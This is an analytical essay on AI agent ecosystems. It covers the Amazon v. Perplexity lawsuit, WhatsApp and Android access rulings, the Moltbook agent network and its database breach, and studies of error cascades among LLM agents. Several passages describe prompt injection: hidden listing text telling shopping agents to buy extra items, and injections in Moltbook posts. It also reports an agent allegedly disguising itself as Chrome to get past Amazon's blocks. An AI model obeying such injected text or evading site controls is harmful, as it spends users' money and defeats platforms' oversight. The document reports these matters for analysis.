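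An agent's identity also does not show on whose behalf it is acting. Eon's engineers found that A2A did not carry the identity of the person who had asked the question, so they had to handle that themselves. Kevin Paige, head of security at C1.ai, says in CBINEWS that the protocols supply the dial tone, but neither determines who is entitled to make the call. When an A2A task needs further authorisation, it pauses, and the client has to obtain the credential outside the protocol. Whoever issues credentials can also refuse or withdraw them.

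Cloud companies are well placed to combine these functions. Google Cloud's *Call an agent using its registry A2A endpoint* explains that a caller needs one Google Cloud permission to look up an agent in its registry and another to call it, and that the call goes through a Google server. Customers' own administrators normally grant these permissions, so Google supplies the access controls but usually doesn't decide who gets access. The service is useful to a company that wants to know what its agents are doing, but a failure or policy change at Google could interrupt calls between two agents that both use an open protocol correctly.

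Control is less likely to gather in the foundation itself. Its governing board decides on budgets and admits new projects, while each project makes its own technical decisions. In bodies of this type, the companies that pay the most usually get board seats, and in this one they include the makers of the leading models and the largest cloud providers. These companies could favour features that suit their own registries or login systems, and they employ many of the engineers with time to write proposals. Anyone who disagreed could copy A2A and develop it separately, since its licence allows that. But agents using the copy would at first have very few others to communicate with, so a threat to leave is credible only if a large group would leave together.

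## Amazon v. Perplexity and the right to keep agents out

Agent protocols such as A2A work only when both sides choose to use them. An agent that uses a website made for people needs no such agreement. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, a start-up best known for its AI search engine, to keep such an agent off its site. The agent is an assistant in Perplexity's web browser, Comet. At a customer's request, it can use their account to search Amazon, fill a basket and pay.

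### How the dispute reached the courts

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not allow the company's AI products in its store, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Browsers normally send each website a user-agent string, a short line of text that names the program making the request. Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognise and block Comet's assistant. Amazon alleges that Comet passed itself off as Google Chrome and got round Amazon's technical defences, according to JD Supra's *Amazon Claims It’s a Victim of AI Lockpicking*. Amazon sent a letter demanding that Perplexity stop, and sued when that failed.

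Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and on a similar California law. Under the federal law, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Customers had allowed the assistant to use their accounts, but Amazon had not given it permission.

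On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of those accounts while the case went on. She thought Amazon would probably win because a customer's permission could not replace Amazon's, but she called it a close question. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, soon paused the order (Weld, 2026, *9th Circ. Pauses Ban On Perplexity Bot's Amazon Shopping*). On 4 August it vacated, or cancelled, the order.

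### Who "accesses" Amazon's computers

The decision depended on the route the data takes. Suppose the café's owner asks Comet to buy 500 paper filters. The browser on the owner's computer fetches a page from Amazon and displays it. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back an instruction, such as to click on the second product. The owner's browser then makes the click. The court concluded from these steps that Perplexity's servers communicate with the customer's computer and never directly with Amazon's, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

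The judges took "access" to mean entering a computer system. The law punishes "whoever" does this without permission, and the judges read that word as covering people and companies but not software. They therefore treated the assistant as a tool, however advanced, and concluded that the customer using it was the one who entered Amazon's system. Since Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers, they did not need to decide whether it had permission. They rejected the California claim for the same reason.

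Amazon had argued that Perplexity's servers were hardly passive if they directed the assistant's actions inside customers' accounts. Perplexity compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a saved address at checkout. The court did not choose between these descriptions (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). Safari is a poor comparison because it does not pick the product. But Amazon's argument is mainly about who makes the decisions, and the court treated the law as being about who gains access.

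The judges also addressed *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision in which the Ninth Circuit held a company liable even though Facebook's users had agreed to let it use their accounts. They distinguished that case because Power's own systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook. The result therefore depends partly on how the agent is built. If Perplexity moved the browser from the café's computer to its own data centre, the owner would make the same request and get the same filters, but Perplexity's machines would be contacting Amazon's. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* points out that a more direct connection, or a more autonomous agent, could still make the company liable.

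The judges also considered that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is a criminal law as well as a civil one, and that courts resolve doubts about the meaning of criminal laws in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity had broken the Act, its customers might have committed a crime by helping. In assessing harm, the judges found Amazon's argument that the assistant might miss the best price weak and abstract, and its security concerns unconvincing. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

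### What Amazon can still do

The ruling did not give Perplexity a right to access Amazon's store. Amazon may still block the assistant by technical means if it can detect it, and a footnote in the opinion preserves Amazon's power to control access through its terms of service. The court also left open claims outside the hacking laws. WSGR Data Advisor mentions trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's property (here, Amazon's servers), and tortious interference, which could include inducing customers to break their contracts with Amazon.

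A breach of contract claim can succeed where a hacking claim has failed. The company hiQ collected public profiles from LinkedIn. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ on the question of hacking, but later that year a lower court found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. According to Ropes & Gray, the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

A contract claim is harder to bring against an agent's maker, because Amazon's customers are the ones who agreed to its terms. Eric Goldman, a law professor, raises this problem in comments published with McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. If the customer is the one accessing Amazon's computers, Amazon might have a claim against the customer. Few shops would want to sue their own customers, but the threat of a lawsuit could discourage some customers from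 using an outside agent.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had applied the wrong standard of review and that the panel's decision could dominate an area with little other case law, according to Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court denied the request on 10 September.

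Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lower court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted, and that Amazon is now relying on contract law. The accusation could matter a great deal if it concerns the route the data takes. The clearest account of how Comet works came from a brief by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and others who supported Perplexity, though the judges found it consistent with what both companies had told them. In the August ruling, the judges were also only predicting who would win on the evidence then available, so the lower court can reach a different result on a fuller record.

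Amazon had opened a second dispute the evening before. Meta had just launched Muse, an assistant that can make purchases, and had refused to remove Amazon from it. On 20 September Amazon began blocking Muse, and its users saw a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating terms they had agreed to. Meta may be in a weaker legal position than Perplexity. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) describes Muse as running on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud. If that machine contacts Amazon directly, the reasoning that protected Perplexity does not obviously cover Meta.

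### Security, advertising and the choice of tool

Amazon has real security reasons for wanting to know when an agent is shopping. A seller could hide text in a product listing that tells visiting agents to buy ten of the item, and an agent vulnerable to prompt injection might do so with the customer's saved card. Amazon would then have to handle the complaint and refund. Amazon also accuses Muse of capturing customers' login details. Meta replies that Muse stores them securely and can use them without seeing them. Both claims could be true, because details that the model cannot read are still stored somewhere Amazon doesn't control.

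Amazon says an agent should identify itself and accept a refusal. Its spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps, which take orders for restaurants, and said a business should be able to decide whether to take part.

Amazon also has a large financial reason to refuse. It earned $68 billion from advertising in 2025, about a tenth of its revenue, and much of that advertising income depends on shoppers seeing sponsored products. An agent looking for the cheapest filters can ignore the ads. If agents placed a tenth of all orders and advertising income fell in proportion, Amazon would lose about $6.8 billion a year while still making every sale. In its appeal, Perplexity accused Amazon of trying to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

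Scot Wingo, who runs a company that helps retailers adapt to AI agents, says in Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) that Amazon wants to be "the front door", where shopping begins, and will fight being reduced to the back end. Amazon has a shopping assistant, Rufus, and is testing an agent called Buy for Me. According to PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand*, Buy for Me can complete purchases from other retailers inside Amazon's app. Amazon therefore runs both a shop that outside agents want to enter and an agent that buys from other shops. The principle it applies to outside agents would also require it to withdraw Buy for Me from any retailer that asked.

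Perplexity argues that an agent has the same permissions as its user. The café's owner may search Amazon, skip the advertisements and buy the cheapest filters by hand, so on this view the owner may also have software do it. Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall* reports that Perplexity calls Amazon's conduct gatekeeping. The argument is strong when the agent does only what the customer asked, but weaker when the agent's maker steers the purchase, because the customer then has to worry about a second company's commercial interests.

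The present rules reward companies for disguising their agents, because Amazon can block an agent that identifies itself, while one that looks like an ordinary browser may get in. This is bad for security and for honest companies. If a faulty agent began ordering 500 boxes of filters instead of 500 filters, Amazon could stop it quickly only if it could tell that agent's orders from everyone else's. Companies would have more reason to identify their agents if doing so gave the agents some protection against being blocked arbitrarily.

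### A cup on the telephone

American telephone customers once had a similar dispute with AT&T. Its terms barred them from attaching any device it had not supplied, even the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that clipped onto the mouthpiece to keep people nearby from overhearing. The FCC sided with AT&T, but in 1956 a federal appeals court overruled it, holding that customers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". The court noted that customers could get the same effect by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, and found it unreasonable to forbid a device that left the hand free. Perplexity similarly argues that customers who can click through Amazon's site themselves should be allowed to have an agent click for them.

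The Carterfone went further by linking the telephone network to another system, two-way radio. Thomas Carter, a Texas businessman, sold it to people who needed to reach someone by radio, for example in an oil field. The user placed an ordinary telephone handset in a cradle, which passed the sound between the telephone and the radio. In 1968 the FCC struck down AT&T's ban on such devices but let telephone companies set reasonable standards to protect the network.

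AT&T then required customers to rent a protective box from it before they could connect their own equipment. In the 1970s the FCC replaced this requirement with a registration system that let any manufacturer sell equipment that met published technical standards. The system worked because somebody other than AT&T decided what was safe. Customers went on to plug in answering machines, fax machines and modems without asking AT&T. It took about twenty years to get from the cup to a workable rule.

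The comparison with agents applies to the customer's own browser but not to the shop's systems. AT&T was a regulated monopoly with a legal duty to serve the public on reasonable terms, and customers who disliked its terms usually had no other telephone company to choose. Amazon has no such general duty, and the café can buy filters elsewhere. The telephone cases also concerned equipment at the customer's end of the line, whereas an agent acts inside the shop's own systems.

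Agents also differ from telephone attachments. The maker of the Hush-A-Phone sold a piece of equipment and had no part in the calls that followed, while Perplexity receives pictures of the pages its customers visit and sends back the next step. An engineer could test a telephone attachment once and expect it to behave the same way a year later, but an agent can change when its maker updates the model. A registration system for agents would therefore need repeated testing and a way to suspend agents that become unsafe.

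### WhatsApp and Android

In two cases, European regulators have used the law to push owners to let competitors in, which goes further than asking whether an owner may treat an unwanted assistant as a hacker. Both cases are separate from the messaging duties in the Digital Markets Act, which concern people writing to each other from different apps.

Several AI companies offered their assistants inside WhatsApp through the service that businesses use to message customers. In October 2025 Meta announced new terms that barred companies whose main product was an AI assistant from that service, leaving Meta's own assistant as the only general one. Italy's competition authority was already investigating how Meta had built that assistant into WhatsApp. It widened the case to cover the new terms and in December ordered Meta to suspend them in Italy. The interim order did not settle whether Meta had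 broken the law.

The European Commission opened its own investigation that month. Meta tried to satisfy it by letting competitors back onto WhatsApp for a fee, but Teresa Ribera, the commissioner for competition, said the fee was too high for them to sustain. On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access (Associated Press, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, ABC News, 2026). Meta had five working days to comply (The Straits Times, *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free*, 2026).

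Meta said it would appeal, objecting that OpenAI and other very large companies would get for free a product that many European businesses pay for. This is a fair complaint about the price, but it doesn't explain the original ban, which no competitor could pay to avoid. The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first, and Meta risks a fine of up to 10 per cent of its annual revenue if it disobeys.

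The Commission published its full decision in October. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that competitors did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressure justified excluding them. The first argument is harder to settle, since people can quickly download an assistant's own app. But Meta AI is already in front of everyone who opens WhatsApp, and the Commission feared that competitors might disappear before an ordinary investigation could finish.

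Meta's position on access has depended on whether it owned the platform. It fought an order to admit other companies' assistants to WhatsApp, and three months later it sent its own assistant into Amazon's store after Amazon had asked Meta not to.

The Digital Markets Act requires Google to give other companies' services the same access to the features of Android, its phone operating system, as its own services have. In January 2026 the Commission opened a six-month proceeding to spell out what this means for AI assistants that compete with Google's Gemini. Google objected that further rules could harm users' privacy and security. The features opened to rival assistants might include waking when the user speaks, reading what is on the screen, or carrying out a task in another app. An assistant that can read the screen and act in other apps could use a shop's app much as the phone's owner does,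 without any agreement with the shop. Opening Android could therefore make it harder for many companies besides Google to keep agents out.

### From the shop to the assistant

*The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways a market could develop if assistant agents act for consumers and service agents act for businesses. One is what it calls agentic walled gardens, where a large company decides which agents may deal with each other on its platform. The other is an open web of agents, where any assistant can approach any business, much as any browser can open any public website.

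"The Agentic Economy" distinguishes unscripted interactions, which no programmer has laid out in advance, from unrestricted ones, in which no company limits who may deal with whom. Better models and protocols can make interactions unscripted, but only market structure and rules can make them unrestricted. For example, Perplexity's Comet browser could already navigate Amazon's shop, and the lawsuit was about whether it was allowed to. Most of the researchers who wrote the paper worked at Microsoft, which sells assistants and would gain from access to other companies' services, but the distinction doesn't depend on that.

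A walled garden has some advantages for users. Its owner can check businesses before admitting them, refund a customer when an agent makes a mistake, and shut out an agent that misbehaves. But the owner can also charge for entry, favour its own services and exclude competitors. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* speculates that a partnership between the two companies could give them great market power, with OpenAI's checkout turning into an Amazon button. That forecast is far from certain, because TechSpot reports that Amazon has been working to block OpenAI's agents along with the others. But a shop of Amazon's size with the right to refuse every agent could also choose to sell entry to a single assistant.

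Forcing a shop to let agents in does not by itself spread this control among more companies. Suppose 100 cafés buy coffee, 70 on marketplace A and 30 on marketplace B, and a roaster sells on both. A law then lets every café's agent search both. The table shows how many cafés the roaster can no longer reach if one company drops it.

| Company that drops the roaster | Agents kept out | Agents let in, largest assistant serves 80 cafés | Agents let in, five assistants serve 20 cafés each |
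|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace A | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| The largest assistant | 0 | 80 | 20 |

Forced access removes A's power over the roaster in both cases, because the agents can find the same beans on B. But if one assistant serves 80 cafés, its maker can do more damage than A could, and the roaster cannot escape by moving to another marketplace. With five equal assistants, the largest loss falls from 70 cafés to 20, so control does spread, but only because there are several assistants.

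The figures exaggerate an assistant's power in one respect, since a café owner who misses the roaster's beans can tell the agent to buy them. They also exaggerate A's weakness, because A may have sellers or delivery services that B lacks. But an assistant's preferences may be harder to notice than a marketplace's. Amazon shoppers can see that some products are labeled "sponsored", while a café owner who receives one recommendation may never learn which roasters the agent passed over or whether any roaster had paid to be recommended.

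A rule that opens shops to agents therefore needs some way to keep the assistants competing with each other. European regulators are looking at part of this problem, since the WhatsApp and Android cases both concern how competing assistants reach users. Competition also depends on whether cafés can leave an assistant they already use. Two of the five makers could merge, or one could pull ahead because its customers don't want to lose its memory of their past orders.

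## Moltbook, a network joined by agents from many owners

Disputes like Amazon's arise when an agent tries to enter a business that already has customers to protect. Moltbook, a discussion site that opened in late January 2026, had no existing customers, and its founders invited all agents to join. The site works like Reddit, with agents posting, commenting and voting in topic-based communities while people may only watch. Within a week, it reported more than 1.5 million registered agents, although no standards body had done any preparatory work and the agents' owners had no contracts with each other.

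### How an agent joined and what brought it back

The agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that runs an AI assistant on its owner's computer, where it can manage files and use messaging apps. Owners created an agent and then told it to join Moltbook (Associated Press, 2026). The agent registered with a key that let it post. Linking the account to a human operator was optional (*OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*, 2026).

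*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) describes two text files that shaped what the agent did next. One set the agent's personality. Moltbook supplied the other, which contained instructions for using the site, suggested topics such as "ask for advice on a tricky problem", and a minimum of four hours between visits. A timer in OpenClaw, called the heartbeat, woke the agent when a visit was due. The agent read what others had written, decided whether to post or comment, and went dormant until the next visit.

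This arrangement gave Moltbook some influence over agents it did not own. The phrase "my human", which Li traces to the site's file, appeared in 17.2 per cent of early content. Each visit also exposed the agent to text from strangers. Li cites a study by the Simula Research Laboratory that found prompt injections in 2.6 per cent of content. At that rate, if the café's owner had sent the ordering agent to Moltbook to read 100 posts per visit, it would have encountered two or three injections each time while running on the computer that held the café's supplier list.

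### 17,000 owners and an open database

On 31 January researchers at the security company Wiz told Moltbook that anyone could read and change its entire database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database contained the keys of 1.5 million agents, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Anyone with an agent's key could post as that agent. Some of the conversations contained keys to other companies' services, so Moltbook's mistake also put accounts on those services at risk. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) found passwords, service keys and the recovery phrases of cryptocurrency wallets that agents had posted publicly.

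The ability to edit posts was more dangerous than the leak, because an attacker could have put a hostile instruction into a popular post for thousands of agents to read on their next visit. After Moltbook's first repairs, outsiders could no longer read the most sensitive records but could still edit posts. Moltbook fixed the last fault about three hours after Wiz first contacted it.

The database also showed that only about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. That average is misleading, because nothing limited how many agents one person could register. Fortune (2026) reported that Gal Nagli, the Wiz researcher, said he had directed his own agent to register a million. If that million is part of the total, the other owners had about 30 agents each.

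Most registered agents never wrote anything. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) counted 184,909 agents that posted or commented in Moltbook's first eight months.

### From launch to Meta

Moltbook went offline after the breach and cancelled every agent's key, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand when it reopened on 3 February. In March Meta announced it was buying the site (Associated Press' *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026)). The founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, joined Meta's AI research unit, and Meta described their work as a way to connect agents through an always-on directory, according to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*. The purchase put the agents' meeting place under one company's control, though the agents still belonged to separate owners.

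The site was still running in October 2026, though much reduced. De Marzo and colleagues found that the number of agents active each week peaked at about 124,000 soon after launch, then fell by more than 90%. Roughly 10,000 new posts still appeared each day, but only a few dozen new agents joined daily.

### How much of the posting was people's doing

Moltbook became famous for posts in which agents founded a religion, claimed to be conscious or proposed a secret language. Li tried to work out how many agents were acting on their own. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at more regular intervals than one that its owner prompts by hand. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap, so an agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. Li classed agents scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those scoring above 1 as human-influenced.

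Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent were autonomous by this measure, 54.8 per cent were human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. None of the six best-known themes began with a clearly autonomous agent.

The figure for human influence is probably too high, because the heartbeat makes an agent visit the site but doesn't make it post. Suppose an agent posts on five visits in a row, finds nothing worth answering on the next ten, and then posts again. The gaps between its posts are 4, 4, 4, 4 and 44 hours, which gives a score of 1.3, so it would count as human-influenced even though no human had intervened.

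Li's main check on the method was the shutdown, which should have affected human-influenced and heartbeat-driven agents differently. But Li reports in one place that the human-influenced agents came back first and in another that the heartbeat-driven agents did. Li also says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, but the reported dates and times imply almost 68.

Other evidence still suggests that people did much of the prompting. Brach and colleagues cite a study in which activity peaked during North American and European business hours, which timers set to run every four hours would not cause by themselves. The Next Web reports that people staged the post about a secret language.

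### Whether the agents influenced each other

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) compared what agents wrote before and after commenting on another agent's post. On average, the agents' later posts were no closer in meaning to that post than their earlier ones. Agents also did not move towards the kind of post that had won them votes. The researchers call this "interaction without influence". In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Using a month of data on 148,000 agents, they found that agents responded strongly to social rewards and converged on the norms of their communities.

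The two studies may have detected different things, since an agent can copy what is in front of it without changing what it usually writes about. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, found such copying among agents from one company's tests after the agents met on public wikis in June 2026. The agents chose pages, names and wording roughly in proportion to how often each appeared in what they could see, so those that wrote first set the convention for later arrivals. These agents all had the same owner, so they are weak evidence of how competitors' agents would treat each other. But such copying matters more than lasting influence in a cascading failure, because an agent needs to act on a false price only once to pass the damage on.

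### One crowded room

Activity on Moltbook was very concentrated. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every account has an equal share and 1 when one account has everything. The coefficient was 0.601 for posts and 0.992 for upvotes, so upvotes were much more concentrated than posts. Brach and colleagues found 67.9 per cent of posts in a single community, called general. In Li's data, four accounts wrote 32 per cent of the comments collected in the early period, nearly all of them on 5 February. De Marzo and colleagues found that spam bots flooded fewer than one post in a hundred over the eight months, but those posts held about half of all stored comments.

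Li and colleagues found, however, that the most influential agents changed from day to day. The site's feed of posts was the lasting hub. In the data for *The Moltbook Illusion*, 85.9 per cent of first contacts between two agents began when one commented on the other's new post. Agents did not need to know each other's addresses, because they all read the same feed.

### Easy to join and easy to leave

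Moltbook shows that agents belonging to thousands of people can gather on one network within days if they run the same software and joining takes one instruction from the owner. A2A, by contrast, had perhaps a thousand published Agent Cards after a year and a half. The comparison is a little unfair to A2A, because a firm that publishes a card is usually offering strangers a service, while posting on Moltbook involves no commitment.

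For the same reason, the episode is poor evidence that agents will form lasting economic ties. Price and colleagues found that only about 1 per cent of the links between agents were mutual: if one agent commented on another's post, the other almost never commented on one of its posts in return. Half of the accounts they observed were active for less than two and a half minutes. However, their sample held fewer than a tenth of the posts that Brach and colleagues collected for the same twelve days, so it must have missed some of those accounts' activity.

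Agents could stop visiting Moltbook without losing a supplier or leaving a bill unpaid. Nothing on the site tested whether they could maintain a business relationship, such as a café's with a roaster that must keep responding, deliver the beans and replace a bad batch. OpenClaw linked the agents more than their conversations did, because a flaw in that software could affect all of them, whether or not they read each other's posts.

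### Copying without checking

Failures can spread from one AI agent to another. By 2024 researchers had shown that harmful instructions can pass between agents. Later experiments suggest that a group can also go wrong without any hostile instruction. Laboratory studies that De Marzo and colleagues cite in their work on the wikis found that agents follow the majority, and that this can lead a group into a state that each agent would have rejected alone.

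Copying others makes sense if agents copy the ones that do best. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) tested this with groups that searched a space for the highest payoff over repeated rounds of guesses. Agents built on language models copied more than human participants did, but copying helped them little. The correlation between how often an agent copied and how much it earned was only 0.25 for these agents, compared with 0.87 to 0.90 for agents that used two standard statistical search methods. In a coffee market, agents that copy this indiscriminately would spread a wrong price about as readily as a right one.

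### Network shape and a stubborn minority

Whether a mistake takes over also depends on which agents are linked. Passaro, Flint and colleagues studied this with a simple game in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (October 2026). Two linked agents each choose one of two words, such as "tall" or "short", and score if they match. Each agent remembers its last five rounds. Agents get no reward for agreement across the whole population.

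The researchers used four language models, Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. They simulated populations of up to 100,000 agents using tables of how likely each model was to choose each word for every possible memory, because asking a model to make every choice would have been far too slow. They arranged the agents in four kinds of network. In the first, every agent could meet every other. In the second, every agent had at least four links, and most had only a few, but some hubs had up to 100. The third had the same minimum but much smaller hubs. In the fourth, every agent had exactly four links.

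For three of the four models, the fully connected network agreed on a word fastest and the network with four links per agent was slowest. Llama did not follow this pattern. QwQ populations of 10,000 took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long with four links per agent as when fully connected, and at most 1.8 times as long with 16. In a few cases, the shape of the network changed which word won. GPT-4o's agents settled on "tall" in at least 99.5 per cent of runs when fully connected, but on "short" in at least 94.5 per cent with four links each.

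Passaro and colleagues then measured how hard it was to overturn an agreement. They took populations of 10,000 that had settled on one word and replaced some of the agents with committed ones, which always chose the other word and never changed. The critical share is the smallest proportion of committed agents that converted the rest in at least half of the runs. These are the medians across models and word pairs:

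| Position of the committed agents | Network with large hubs | Network with small hubs |
|---|---|---|
| The best-connected places | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random places | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| The least-connected places | 34.9% | 15.4% |

In the network with large hubs, 260 committed agents in the right places could have the same effect as 1,600 placed at random. Targeting hubs took the fewest committed agents, or tied for the fewest, in every condition. Results varied widely around the medians, however. The average critical share for hubs was 9 per cent, and a few agreements held until nearly the whole population were committed agents.

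When the committed agents were placed at random, most models were harder to convert if every agent could meet every other. For the word that Phi-4 preferred, the median critical share of committed agents was 28.8 per cent in the fully connected network and 12.8 per cent when each agent had four links. Llama showed the opposite pattern for its preferred word, with 23.7 per cent in the fully connected network and 30.7 per cent with four links each. For most of these models, then, a few very well-connected agents made agreement more fragile than many evenly spread links did.

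The game differs from a cascading failure in a market. Neither word is wrong, so an agent loses nothing by agreeing on either, but a café that accepts a false price loses money and may notice. The committed agents also never switched words, whereas an agent that makes an honest mistake can be corrected. The four models date from 2024 and early 2025 and differed considerably, so newer ones may have different thresholds. The advantage of attacking hubs is likely to be more general, because it appeared with every model and agrees with older work on simpler simulated agents.

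### Why a hub speeds agreement and error alike

Hubs take part in more exchanges than other agents. In the network with large hubs, the best-connected agents had about twelve times as many links as the least-connected half. Passaro and colleagues found that these hubs usually reached agreement slightly earlier than the rest, and that once agreement was well advanced, their lead came entirely from having more exchanges.

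A small example shows why this has both benefits and drawbacks. Suppose 101 agents pass messages along their links once a minute. They could form a ring, in which each agent has two neighbours, or 100 cafés' agents could all connect to one central agent. The ring needs 101 links and the central arrangement needs 100. Suppose one café's agent then reports that the coffee harvest has failed.

| | Ring | Central hub |
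|---|---|---|
| Links | 101 | 100 |
| Minutes until everyone has the report | 50 | 2 |
| Agents that have it after 30 minutes | 61 | 101 |
| Average number reached if each link has an even chance of carrying it | 3 | 26 |

These figures are the same whether the report is true or false. If it is true, the hub lets every café order early. If it is false, someone who spots the error after half an hour can still warn 40 agents in the ring, but none with the hub. The last row matters most for messages that agents often ignore, which soon die out in the ring but have a hundred chances to continue with the hub.

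De Marzo and colleagues warn that misinformation on Moltbook could persist indefinitely and reach the whole population through its hubs. They base this warning on models of how diseases spread, and did not observe such spread on the site.

A hub is also the best place to stop an error. If the central agent checks reports before passing them on, it protects 99 other cafés, while a single careful agent in the ring blocks the report in only one direction. Li credits an intervention by Moltbook with ending the flood of comments from four accounts, whose share fell from 32.1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. When Moltbook cancelled every key after the breach, it cut all its agents off from each other at once. No one could do that to agents that deal directly over A2A. Moltbook can use this power against honest agents as well as harmful ones, and since Meta bought Moltbook, the power has belonged to a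 company with agents of its own.

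## The 1990 telephone outage and faults that AI models share

In January 1990 AT&T carried about 70 per cent of American long-distance calls through 114 large computerised switches, which all ran the same software. On the afternoon of 15 January the switches began shutting down and restarting, one after another, and for nine hours about half the calls on the network failed. AT&T owned every switch, but separately built agents with thousands of owners can face the same danger if they run the same software, as the agents on Moltbook did.

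### How one recovery caused the next failure

*Cause of AT&T network failure* (Neumann, 1990) relays an account by Larry Seese, AT&T's director of technology development. A piece of equipment attached to the New York switch developed a fault. As was normal, the switch stopped taking calls for four to six seconds while it reset the equipment, and sent the other switches a message to stop routing calls to it.

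The trouble began when the New York switch came back. In mid-December AT&T had loaded new software into all 114 switches to make recovery faster. Under the old software, a recovered switch sent a message that it was working again, and the others double-checked. The new software skipped that message, and a recovered switch just started sending calls. When the first call reached another switch, that switch updated its records to show New York back in service. If a second call arrived during the update, the software failed, and the switch shut itself down to keep the problem from spreading.

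In *All Circuits are Busy Now*, a student paper on the outage, Burke (1995) puts the gap between the two calls at less than ten milliseconds and traces the fault to a single line of code. The line should have ended one small step of the program but ended a larger one, so the switch skipped the preparation for the second call and overwrote data it needed. Each switch had a backup processor, but it ran the same code, and another pair of closely spaced calls shut it down too.

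When the second switch recovered, it sent out the calls that had piled up, and they reached its neighbours in quick succession. Calls spaced further apart would have done no harm, but these triggered the same fault in the neighbours, which also shut down. When the neighbours recovered, they caused other switches to shut down in the same way. Seese said this happened in every switch "over and over again". AT&T ended the outage by reducing the number of messages on the network the switches used to coordinate, which gave the switches time to finish resetting.

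The outage lasted from 2:25 to 11:30 p.m., according to Sims (1990), in *A.T.&T. Pinpoints Cause of Phone Disruption*. Customers dialled 148 million calls that day and 83 million went through. Many of the 65 million failed calls were probably repeat attempts by the same people. On a typical business day, 80 to 85 million of 110 million calls were completed, according to AT&T's own questions and answers about the outage, preserved in an online digest with letters from Tamkin (1990) and others. Some calls always fail because the line is busy or the caller gives up.

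### A correlated failure and a cascading failure at once

The failure was correlated because all 114 switches had the same fault, and cascading because each switch's recovery could trigger that fault in the switches linked to it. The outage needed both the shared fault and the links. Suppose a recovering switch sends calls to ten neighbours, and each neighbour has a one in five chance of receiving two of them at the wrong moment. If all ten run the faulty code, each recovery causes two more failures on average. The number of failures then doubles every round and passes 114 in the seventh.

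If only a third of the neighbours run the faulty code, each recovery causes 0.67 further failures on average, and the failures soon stop. They also stop if all the neighbours run the code but lighter traffic reduces the chance of failure from one in five to one in twenty. AT&T's engineers reduced the traffic because they could do that much faster than they could correct the software.

AT&T's main competitors, MCI and Sprint, used the same new switching technology but reported no problems on their own networks, according to *Computer Failure Disrupts A.T.&T. Long Distance* (Sims, 1990). Companies can evidently share a technology without sharing every fault in it. This is mildly reassuring about MCP and A2A, because two agents can use the same protocol and run different code, although agents built with the same official toolkit do share that toolkit's code.

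Some customers escaped the outage by multi-homing. The Pacific Stock Exchange had designed its trading network to switch to another carrier. Customers without a backup carrier struggled to arrange one that afternoon. AT&T's operators at first refused to tell callers how to reach its competitors, and when its engineers tried to move one business's toll-free service to another carrier, they could not make the connection.

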